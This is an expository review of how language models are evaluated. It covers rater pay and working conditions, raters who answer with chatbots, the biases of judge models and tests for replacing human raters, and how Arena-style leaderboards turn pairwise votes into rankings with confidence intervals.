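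Group membership can have a weak effect on individual votes and still reorder a leaderboard. If one group prefers model A to model B 54% of the time and an equally large group does so 46% of the time, group membership explains only 0.64% of the variation in votes (0.04² / 0.25), and knowing a voter's group barely helps predict that voter's choice. But with several thousand votes from each group, the individual variation averages out, and A reliably beats B in the first group and loses in the second. HUMAINE's rank shifts are therefore compatible with Hu and Collier's small percentages.

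Demographic data therefore say little about what an individual rater thinks, but they help check whether a ranking holds for different users. Age deserves priority in studies of chatbot preferences in the UK and US, though HUMAINE alone is weak evidence for extending that to other countries or tasks. The choice of rater pool probably matters more than the demographic mix within it. Experts and lay raters disagreed on a third of the DICES conversations, and scores from the two panels that rated the SummEval summaries were almost uncorrelated.

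### What each way of paying rewards

Pay influences both who takes the work and how they do it.

*Hourly pay* gives raters no incentive to rush or to be careful. Employers worried about slow work may set a time limit for each task, which brings back the pressure to rush.

*Piece rates* pay a fixed sum per item, which rewards speed. At 20 cents a comparison, a rater who takes a minute on each earns $12 an hour, and one who skims each in 20 seconds earns $36. Much of the pay that studies describe as hourly also rewards speed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports paying crowdworkers Prolific's recommended $12 an hour, 1.6 times the US minimum wage. The researchers set the payment by estimating how long the task would take, and raised it if the estimate proved too short. This was fair to slow workers, but anyone who finished early presumably kept the full amount, so it still rewarded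 haste.

Bonuses for agreeing with the majority are meant to reward accuracy, and they do when the majority is right and raters cannot guess its answer without doing the work. On questions of taste, they reward conformity. If a rater prefers reply B but expects 70% of the others to choose A, a ten-cent bonus is worth seven cents on average for voting A and three cents for voting honestly. Agreement coefficients would rise while the ratings became less informative, and the minority views that DICES was built to record would disappear first. Paying for correct answers to hidden test questions avoids this, but only where a correct answer exists.

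Arena's voters are unpaid but use the models for free, and voting is optional. Nobody earns more by voting quickly, and users have an interest in the answers to their own questions. However, nothing rewards them for checking a reply, and someone with a stake in a model's rank has a motive to vote that is unrelated to quality. The arrangement also raises a question of fairness, because Arena sells AI companies analyses drawn from its users' activity. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after its launch.

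Some raters get neither money nor a product. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used three Polish psychology students, working as unpaid interns, to rate questionnaire items. They had training and written instructions and did not know the study's hypothesis, so their ratings may well be good. But students who depend on an internship are less free to refuse or complain than raters recruited through an online platform.

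To test directly whether higher pay improves ratings, researchers would randomly assign similar raters to different pay levels for the same items, then compare their answers with trusted ones. Figures on what raters earn cannot isolate the effect of pay, because better-paid jobs also tend to attract different people and come with different training and deadlines.

### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

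Academic crowdwork pays modestly. The PRISM and HUMAINE raters earned £9 an hour. HUMAINE's task took about 15 minutes, so each of its participants cost roughly £2.25 before platform fees. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports $16 an hour for Prolific workers who checked judgements about legal evidence. Homan and colleagues state only that the DICES contractors' pay complied with living-wage laws, and withhold the amount, citing privacy. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that such gaps in pay reporting are common, especially in studies that evaluate models.

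The people who rate outputs for commercial developers are harder to survey. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% of respondents received pay for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce effective pay to $11.76 an hour.

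Several of the complaints are directly relevant to rating quality. More than half of the workers with a time limit felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Raters in that position have to guess or skim, and the resulting labels look the same as careful ones. The survey comes from organisations that campaign on these issues, and its 160 respondents may not be typical of the workforce, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

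Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, found that on 4 December 2026 the typical advertised rate in its law, medicine and finance category ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The category is broad, so the two companies may want quite different people. Advertised rates also do not show how many hours of work anyone gets.

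Highly paid raters can also differ in experience. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees among these raters. A new law graduate and a lawyer with 20 years in practice might both appear in an evaluation as "legal experts", so it helps to know raters' experience as well as their field.

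The work can also be insecure. One worker, under the pseudonym Katya, described it in the 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). She worked through Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data from professionals and says about 30,000 of them use its platform each week. Managers never told her whose model she was training. Her first project paused after two days, and a supervisor then cancelled it. Her next job was to grade real chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. The induction was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid of losing this job too.

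This is one person's account, but it shows how insecure work could affect ratings. Tired people make more mistakes, and raters who don't know what a model is for cannot easily judge whether its replies suit that purpose.

Monitoring is another source of conflict. Katya had to install tracking software on her computer. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, October 2026) reported accusations that Scale AI, another data supplier, was spying on the people who train AI models. Employers have a legitimate reason to want some oversight, because a rater working alone at home can ask a chatbot for the answer.

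### Raters who use AI to answer

Researchers raised the problem of crowdworkers using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models when producing text. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

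Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed at least one AI-generated response. The share who received such responses is probably higher, because many cases go unnoticed; among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed at least one. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

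The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues that workers had used AI. Nearly two-thirds mentioned a writing style typical of AI, and as many mentioned unusually fast answers. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, and five ran detection software, which is unreliable. Most of the 44 had expected the problem. Among those who took precautions, 68% warned workers against using AI, 61% added attention checks and 32% disabled copying and pasting. A determined worker with a second device can get around all of these measures.

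The researchers' responses varied as much as their methods. Just over half excluded the suspect answers, while 14% kept some without marking them. Seven withheld payment, which is hard to defend when the evidence is a hunch about style, because a fluent writer or a fast reader could lose a day's earnings for doing the job well.

Whether AI use spoils the data depends on the task. Raters may do a better job of checking a factual claim if they use a chatbot to find a source, provided they check the source. But if they ask the chatbot which reply is nicer, its answer is recorded as a human preference.

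Preference ratings are especially vulnerable because the evidence so far concerns written answers, and a pairwise vote leaves no writing to examine. HUMAINE used a language model to flag lazy or repetitive chat messages, and the researchers removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings. That check did not cover how participants made their judgments.

Votes copied from a chatbot are especially harmful when evaluators use them to test a judge model. If the judge agrees with genuine human votes 70% of the time, and 30% of the votes come from a chatbot whose verdicts always match the judge's, the measured agreement will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. The judge would look nine points better than it is, and hiring more raters from the same pool would not reveal the error. Evaluators can look for it by collecting a small share of the votes in supervised sessions, from similar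 raters on the same items, and checking whether those votes agree with the judge less often than the rest.

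## How reliable are automated metrics and judge models?

Evaluators usually assess a metric by how well it agrees with human ratings, so any flaw in those ratings also affects the assessment. A metric's reliability also depends on what it is used for, because grading single outputs and ranking whole systems are different tasks.

### Single outputs and whole systems

*Item-level agreement* is how well a metric matches human judgments on individual outputs or pairs of outputs. For pairwise votes, it is the share of pairs on which the metric and the rater pick the same output. *System-level agreement* is how well the metric matches people in ranking whole systems. Evaluators average each system's human ratings and metric scores, then check whether both averages put the systems in the same order. One common measure is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do.

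A metric can score individual outputs inaccurately and still rank systems well, because random errors average out. Suppose system A's outputs are 0.2 points better than system B's on a five-point scale, and the metric's score for each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. For a single pair of outputs, the metric will score A's higher only 56% of the time. Over 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.045, so the metric will almost always rank A first.

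Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) describe comparisons based only on metric scores as biased, because averaging does not remove errors that favour one system.

System-level agreement can also overstate how well a metric ranks similar systems. If five of ten systems are strong and five are weak, a metric that separates the two groups but orders the systems within each group at random will still get about 35 of the 45 pairs right, or 78%. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the systems were of similar quality, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. A metric therefore needs testing on systems as close in quality as the ones it will rank.

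### When most answers pass

If raters pass 90% of outputs, a judge model that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0, because chance agreement is also 90%. A judge that passes 88% of the good outputs and fails 90% of the bad ones is far more useful, even though it agrees with the raters on only 88.2% of outputs.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting Youden's J, which avoids this problem:

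J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the more useful one has a J of 0.78.

J also determines how much a judge shrinks the differences between systems. If a system's true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

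(1 − specificity) + J × θ

If a judge has a J of 0.78 and is equally accurate on both systems, a true 10-point gap between them will appear as 7.8 points.

That condition often fails. Fiedler had judge models grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. In maths, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, its J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The two models' true accuracy in maths differed by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Human labels can correct such errors, but labels collected on one system's answers may not correct the judge's errors on another's.

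Rating scales have a similar problem when most items get the same score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six judge models with the three experts who had scored the SummEval summaries. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts' scores, while a small Mistral model's had a correlation of only 0.12. But on a measure of how often a judge came at least as close to the other experts as a randomly chosen expert did, Mistral scored 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to label imbalance. If nearly every summary deserves a 5 for fluency, a judge that nearly always gives a 5 will be close to the experts without identifying the bad summaries.

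### From MT-Bench to current judges

The best-known agreement figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In the MT-Bench data that Calderon and colleagues used, where a tie was one of three options, experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the six judge models, matched the experts' majority 68% of the time.

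Newer judges are much better at spotting correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models. For hard items, it used JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Kappa on these pairs was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the correct answer comes first half the time, a kappa of 0.31 means about 65% accuracy and 0.88 means about 94%.

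Preference questions, by contrast, often have no correct answer. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) took items with at least three human ratings and replaced one rating with a judge model's. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, agreement among people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a rater and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra did. Current judges thus agree with raters about as well as raters agree with each other, but agreement on this kind of question is low.

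### Order and length

A judge has an *order bias* if it favours an output because of its position. Evaluators usually test for this by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counting how often the verdict changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no order bias in any of the five 2026 language models it tested as judges, but did find it in eight "typed decision models", the alternative kind of judge it studied. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that judge images as well as text varied widely in their robustness to a change of order. Swapping the order doubles the number of judge calls, but is still worthwhile for any judge that evaluators have not already tested.

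The evidence on length bias in judge models is contradictory. *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, where 0 means no bias. It cautions that this result covers one rubric and one way of measuring the bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

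*MM-JudgeBias* separated length from content by rewording replies to say the same thing in more words, and found its judges more vulnerable to this than to a change of order. *Judging the Judges* tested both padded and shortened replies. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded completeness, while the other three judges favoured length regardless of content. Evaluators can run the same check on their own judge and rubric by padding a sample of outputs, which is safer than relying on a published figure for another task.

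### Preference for a judge's own outputs

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *MM-JudgeBias* compared the average scores judges gave to three models' replies and found that judges tended to rate their own replies more highly.

A judge model may give its own outputs higher average scores because they are better, so higher scores alone don't prove bias. A fair test compares the judge's preferences with people's on the same pairs of outputs. If the judge prefers its own outputs in 60% of pairs and people prefer them in 58%, the excess is only two percentage points.

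Judge models' preference for their own responses also varies by model. *Judging the Judges* tested judges on 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude replies and found that they did not consistently favour their own family. Arena's finding that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do may therefore not apply to every judge.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The same model can be a good or a bad judge depending on its prompt. Omar and colleagues tested three prompts on 20 datasets. One gave only instructions, one added examples with human labels, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. A fourth method took the majority verdict of those three. The researchers counted how often each judge passed their test for replacing a human rater, which is explained below.

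| Judge | Instructions only | With examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41% | 29% | 29% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% | 24% | 29% | 41% |

No method was best for every judge; examples helped Gemini but hurt GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all combinations of judge and dataset, 35% passed with step-by-step reasoning and 47% with at least one method. The 47% is somewhat inflated because each judge had several attempts on the same data. An evaluator who tries many prompts should choose one using some of the human-labelled items and test it on the rest.

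### GDPval: checking a grader against experts

*GDPval* shows how well an automated grader can replace experts on tasks that take a human professional seven hours on average. OpenAI's expert comparisons covered 220 of these tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at a task. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

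OpenAI also built a grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, it scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work was better. Agreement between a human verdict *H* and an automated verdict *A* is then

1 − |H − A|

so a win against a tie counts as half an agreement. On this measure, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

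Choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%. Experts scored 20.8 points above that and the grader scored 15.7 points above it, so the five-point gap between them is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

These percentages also depend on how good the models are. If a weak model's work earns an average score of 0.2, a grader that always prefers the human's work will reach 80% agreement without reading anything. This may partly explain why both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. *GDPval* argues that agreement coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha are less suitable for ordered scores like these, but alpha has a version for ordered scales that would have made the comparison clearer.

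The grader agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's strongest models. *GDPval* suggests self-preference as the reason. Strong models are also harder to grade, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work from other companies' models.

OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. For example, the grader has no internet access and can run only Python code. *GDPval*'s revised text keeps the agreement figures and adds that the grader uses a rubric written by a trained expert and reviewed by someone from the relevant occupation. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method of grading.

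The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA without human graders. It uses the same tasks as GDPval but compares models with each other. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an early version with a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three judge models replaced that judge in June 2026.

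A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but it cannot remove errors that its members share, which seem to be common. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the requests that made language models change their verdicts were largely the same as those that affected typed decision models, with a correlation of 0.95.

Judge models now affect many headline results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, which do not include GDPval-AA. Language models help to grade at least three of the nine, and those three account for 30% of the index. Other parts of the index use executable tests, but code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to reviewers.

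### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test of whether a judge model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. If they are equally close, both get credit.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge gets credit, and the same share for the rater.
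4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The test allows a margin because judge models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose an expert is closer to the other raters on 20 of 100 items, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the expert scores 0.85 and the judge 0.80. The judge succeeds against this expert with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1, because 100 items are too few to show that the true gap is below 0.1. A judge that passes is therefore not much worse than a person, and the test is most lenient when the judge would replace experts. That leniency makes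 sense given what experts cost, but it is a questionable default for medical or safety ratings.

At least one model passed the test on each of nine datasets, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench item had only about two expert ratings, so setting one expert aside usually left a single rating to compare against. Such comparisons are noisy, which makes the test hard to pass, so the result does not prove that the models were worse than the experts.

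The test assumes that the remaining raters' collective opinion is a good substitute for the truth. For categorical labels, the ideal judge under this test always predicts the majority vote. A judge that detects an error most raters miss therefore loses credit for it.

### Replacing one rating at a time

The alternative annotator test also needs the same raters to label all the items, which is rare in crowdwork. *AltRA-Test*, a successor from November 2026, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the rise in disagreement (one minus alpha) is clearly less than 10%. On SummEval, alpha among people was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha had to stay above 0.56. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, alpha fell to 0.54, so it failed.

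Results depended heavily on the task. With step-by-step prompts, every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha fell from 0.90 to at most 0.61.

The test assumes that human raters agree to a meaningful extent. When Omar and colleagues simulated raters who barely agreed, with an alpha below 0.1, a judge that answered at random began to pass. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, so for many preference ratings, passing the test would be little evidence that a judge is reliable.

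The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters, or show that the raters were the right people to ask. On SummEval, experts' and crowdworkers' scores were almost uncorrelated, so a judge that could replace one group might not be able to replace the other. A judge can also pass the test for the whole pool of raters but fail it for some groups within the pool. On the DICES safety conversations, four judges passed when each used its best prompt, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

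### When several ratings are defensible

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that each item has one correct rating. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another, but raters who must choose "yes" or "no" can't record both readings. Guerdan and colleagues instead consider every answer a rater would find reasonable.

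Suppose raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, and 30% think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 40% would accept either. If everyone has to pick one answer and three-quarters of the last group pick "no", the result is 40% "yes" and 60% "no". The usual check would then count a judge's "yes" as wrong, although 70% of raters consider it reasonable. A platform whose policy is to remove comments that at least half of raters consider reasonable to call toxic would wrongly keep this one if it relied on the forced answers.

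Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. In the March 2025 version of their paper, the judge chosen with the usual method performed 34% worse than the judge chosen with their own method.

Their method does not need a single correct rating, but it assumes that all raters are equally prone to careless errors on a given item, and that people who find the same answers reasonable are equally likely to pick each one. The first assumption seems doubtful because Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also gave systematically lower harm scores.

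Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by changing how raters can answer. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

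## How are many ratings combined into one ranking?

An evaluation often needs one rule to combine several raters' judgements of an output into a label or score, and another to combine the results for many outputs into a ranking of systems. Leaderboards built on pairwise votes usually need only the second rule, because each comparison gets a single vote.

### Several ratings of one item

Suppose five raters score how harmful a reply is from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5.

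*Majority vote* keeps the label that most raters chose. If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful, the reply is labeled harmless by three votes to two. The label doesn't show how large the majority was or how strongly the minority objected.

*Averaging* gives 2.8. It uses every score but doesn't show how much the raters disagreed, since scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 have the same average. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a harsh rater shifts the average of every item they score.

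*Discussion to consensus* lets raters correct misreadings, such as a joke that two of the five took literally. But their final scores are no longer independent, and may reflect only the view of the most confident or senior person. The SummEval experts agreed far more once they could see each other's scores, which could be because they corrected mistakes or because they conformed. Evaluators who use discussion should keep the scores raters gave beforehand.

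*Keeping the whole distribution* preserves the disagreement among raters, but somebody still has to decide what share of "harmful" ratings is too high. It also requires more raters per item, and it loses track of who gave which score unless the dataset identifies the raters.

The *Dawid–Skene model*, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It works without any known correct answers:

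1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. From those answers, estimate how often each rater calls a harmful reply harmless, and the reverse.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a reply harmful and the other two call it harmless. If harmful and harmless replies are equally common, the odds that the reply is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%, so the more accurate rater outweighs the other two.

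This calculation assumes that every item has one true label and that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters share a misconception, the model will rate someone who avoids it as unreliable. It will also rate someone who sincerely holds a minority view as unreliable, so it suits factual questions better than questions of taste.

### From votes to strengths

Arena ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model. Without the terms for style control, the model turns two systems' strengths, *s*, into a probability that A beats B:

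P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A beats B in 75% of votes, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. This allows a leaderboard to rank systems that nobody has compared directly. But multiplying the odds is a strong assumption, because A's real win rate against C might be 60%, in which case no three strengths would fit all three results.

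*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. When every vote has equal weight, each system's predicted number of wins at those strengths equals its actual number. Only differences between strengths matter, so the software can set one system's strength to zero.

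*Arena-Rank*, which Arena published under its former name, LMArena, introduces the open-source package behind its leaderboards and shows how to download a set of votes, fit the model and print the ratings in a few lines of code. Arena rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings, a change that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, and a 25-point lead means 54%.

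The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each system. Dropping ties instead can make a close contest look one-sided. If A wins 30 votes, B wins 10 and 60 are ties, A's win rate is 60% when ties count as half-wins and 75% when they are dropped. Neither method predicts how often raters will call a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-based Chatbots* adds a separate model of ties and reports a significantly better fit to the observed votes.

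Arena's users can also vote that both replies are bad. Counting these votes as ties hides the fact that the users disliked both replies. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) instead discards these votes entirely.

### Why Arena stopped using Elo updates

Arena began with Elo updates, the method that chess federations use. After each vote, a system's rating changes by

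K × (result − predicted probability of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, each wins once, and K is 32. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, so its loss in the second vote costs 17.5 points, and it finishes at 998.5 against B's 1001.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. Bradley–Terry gives a tie in both cases because it fits all the votes at once and ignores their order.

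LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group that launched the site, explains the change. Elo ratings had varied so much that LMSYS had been shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. Elo suits chess because players improve and game results arrive from all over the world, but LMSYS had the entire vote history, and most of its models did not change.

That last assumption can fail, since companies sometimes update a model without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, and when it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out that a running score adapts when conditions change but never settles, while the reverse is true of a fit to all the votes.

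### Confidence intervals and possible ranks

Arena has used two methods to calculate how uncertain a rating is. The *bootstrap* draws votes at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then refits the model. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the confidence interval. The *sandwich* formula calculates the interval without resampling, from the differences between the votes and the model's predictions. Chiang and colleagues chose it because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. It also remains valid in large samples when real win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, although the interval then describes the best-fitting strengths rather than true ones. Arena-Rank also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap.

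LMArena turns these intervals into a range of possible ranks. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Applying this rule to the ten models in Arena-Rank's example gives the following ranges for the top four:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
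|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |

The site used to show only the best possible rank, which favored new models because their few votes gave them wide intervals. TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a leaderboard for synthetic voices that instead ranks systems by the lower end of their intervals, so a new system needs more votes to rank highly.

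On specialised leaderboards, the ranges of possible ranks can be so wide that the order means little. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model's possible ranks on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1 to 29. Even these ranges account only for random variation in the votes, not for an unrepresentative set of voters.

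### When preferences form a circle

Some preferences do not fit any ranking, however many votes there are. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three systems:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. This pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) explains that no ranking can agree with all the pairwise results in such a cycle.

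Each system wins half of its votes, so Bradley–Terry ranks them as a three-way tie. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but in each pair one system actually wins 67% of the time. More votes would only narrow the intervals around the tie. A reader would conclude that raters can't tell the systems apart, although each rater has a clear order of preference. A table of head-to-head win rates would show the cycle.

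The tie also depends on how often raters see each pair. If the site showed A against B twice as often as the other two pairs, an unweighted fit would put A first, C second and B last, with A about 47 points above B, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Sargent and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever real preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry formula, even with unlimited votes. Arena shows users closely matched models more often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. In this example, votes on A against B would count half as much, and the three-way tie would return.

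How often cycles occur depends on the voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies the case where all rankings are equally likely. With three raters and three systems, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of accuracy, speed and output length as voters and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU. However, it searched every trio of metrics and models, and counted a subject if it found even one cycle.

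*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head in early Arena data, so no cycle affected first place. But some of the other win rates broke stricter consistency rules that Bradley–Terry implies. Cycles therefore seem to be less of a problem when choosing a clear leader from human votes than when combining metrics that measure different things.

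### Whose votes decide the leader

A ranking can also change when the mix of voters changes. Suppose one group prefers A to B 60% of the time and another does so only 20% of the time. If the first group casts a share *w* of the votes, A's overall win rate is

0.6w + 0.2(1 − w)

A's overall win rate exceeds 50% only when *w* is above 75%. A wins 40% of the time when each group casts the same number of votes, and 52% when the first group casts 80% of them.

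Arena's voters choose whether to take part, so the mix of voters depends partly on who happens to hear about the site. In roughly the first 240,000 votes, 77% of conversations were in English. If English speakers were the first group in this example and everyone else the second, A would lead with 50.8%.

Evaluators can correct the mix by *reweighting*. They multiply each vote by its group's share of the target population divided by its group's share of the votes. If the two groups are equally large in the population but the first casts 800 of 1,000 votes, its votes get a weight of 0.625 and the second group's get 2.5. A's win rate falls from 52% to 40%. The corrected rate is less precise, because the 1,000 weighted votes are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. Reweighting also requires information about voters. HUMAINE collected this information to match the census, but Arena's public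 data doesn't include it.

Statistics can't determine which population a ranking should represent. A company selling a chatbot in Brazil might reasonably give heavy weight to ratings from Brazilian users, while a public leaderboard has no such obvious audience.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Checking every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. The refit confirmed every change they report, but the search may have missed smaller sets.

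| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
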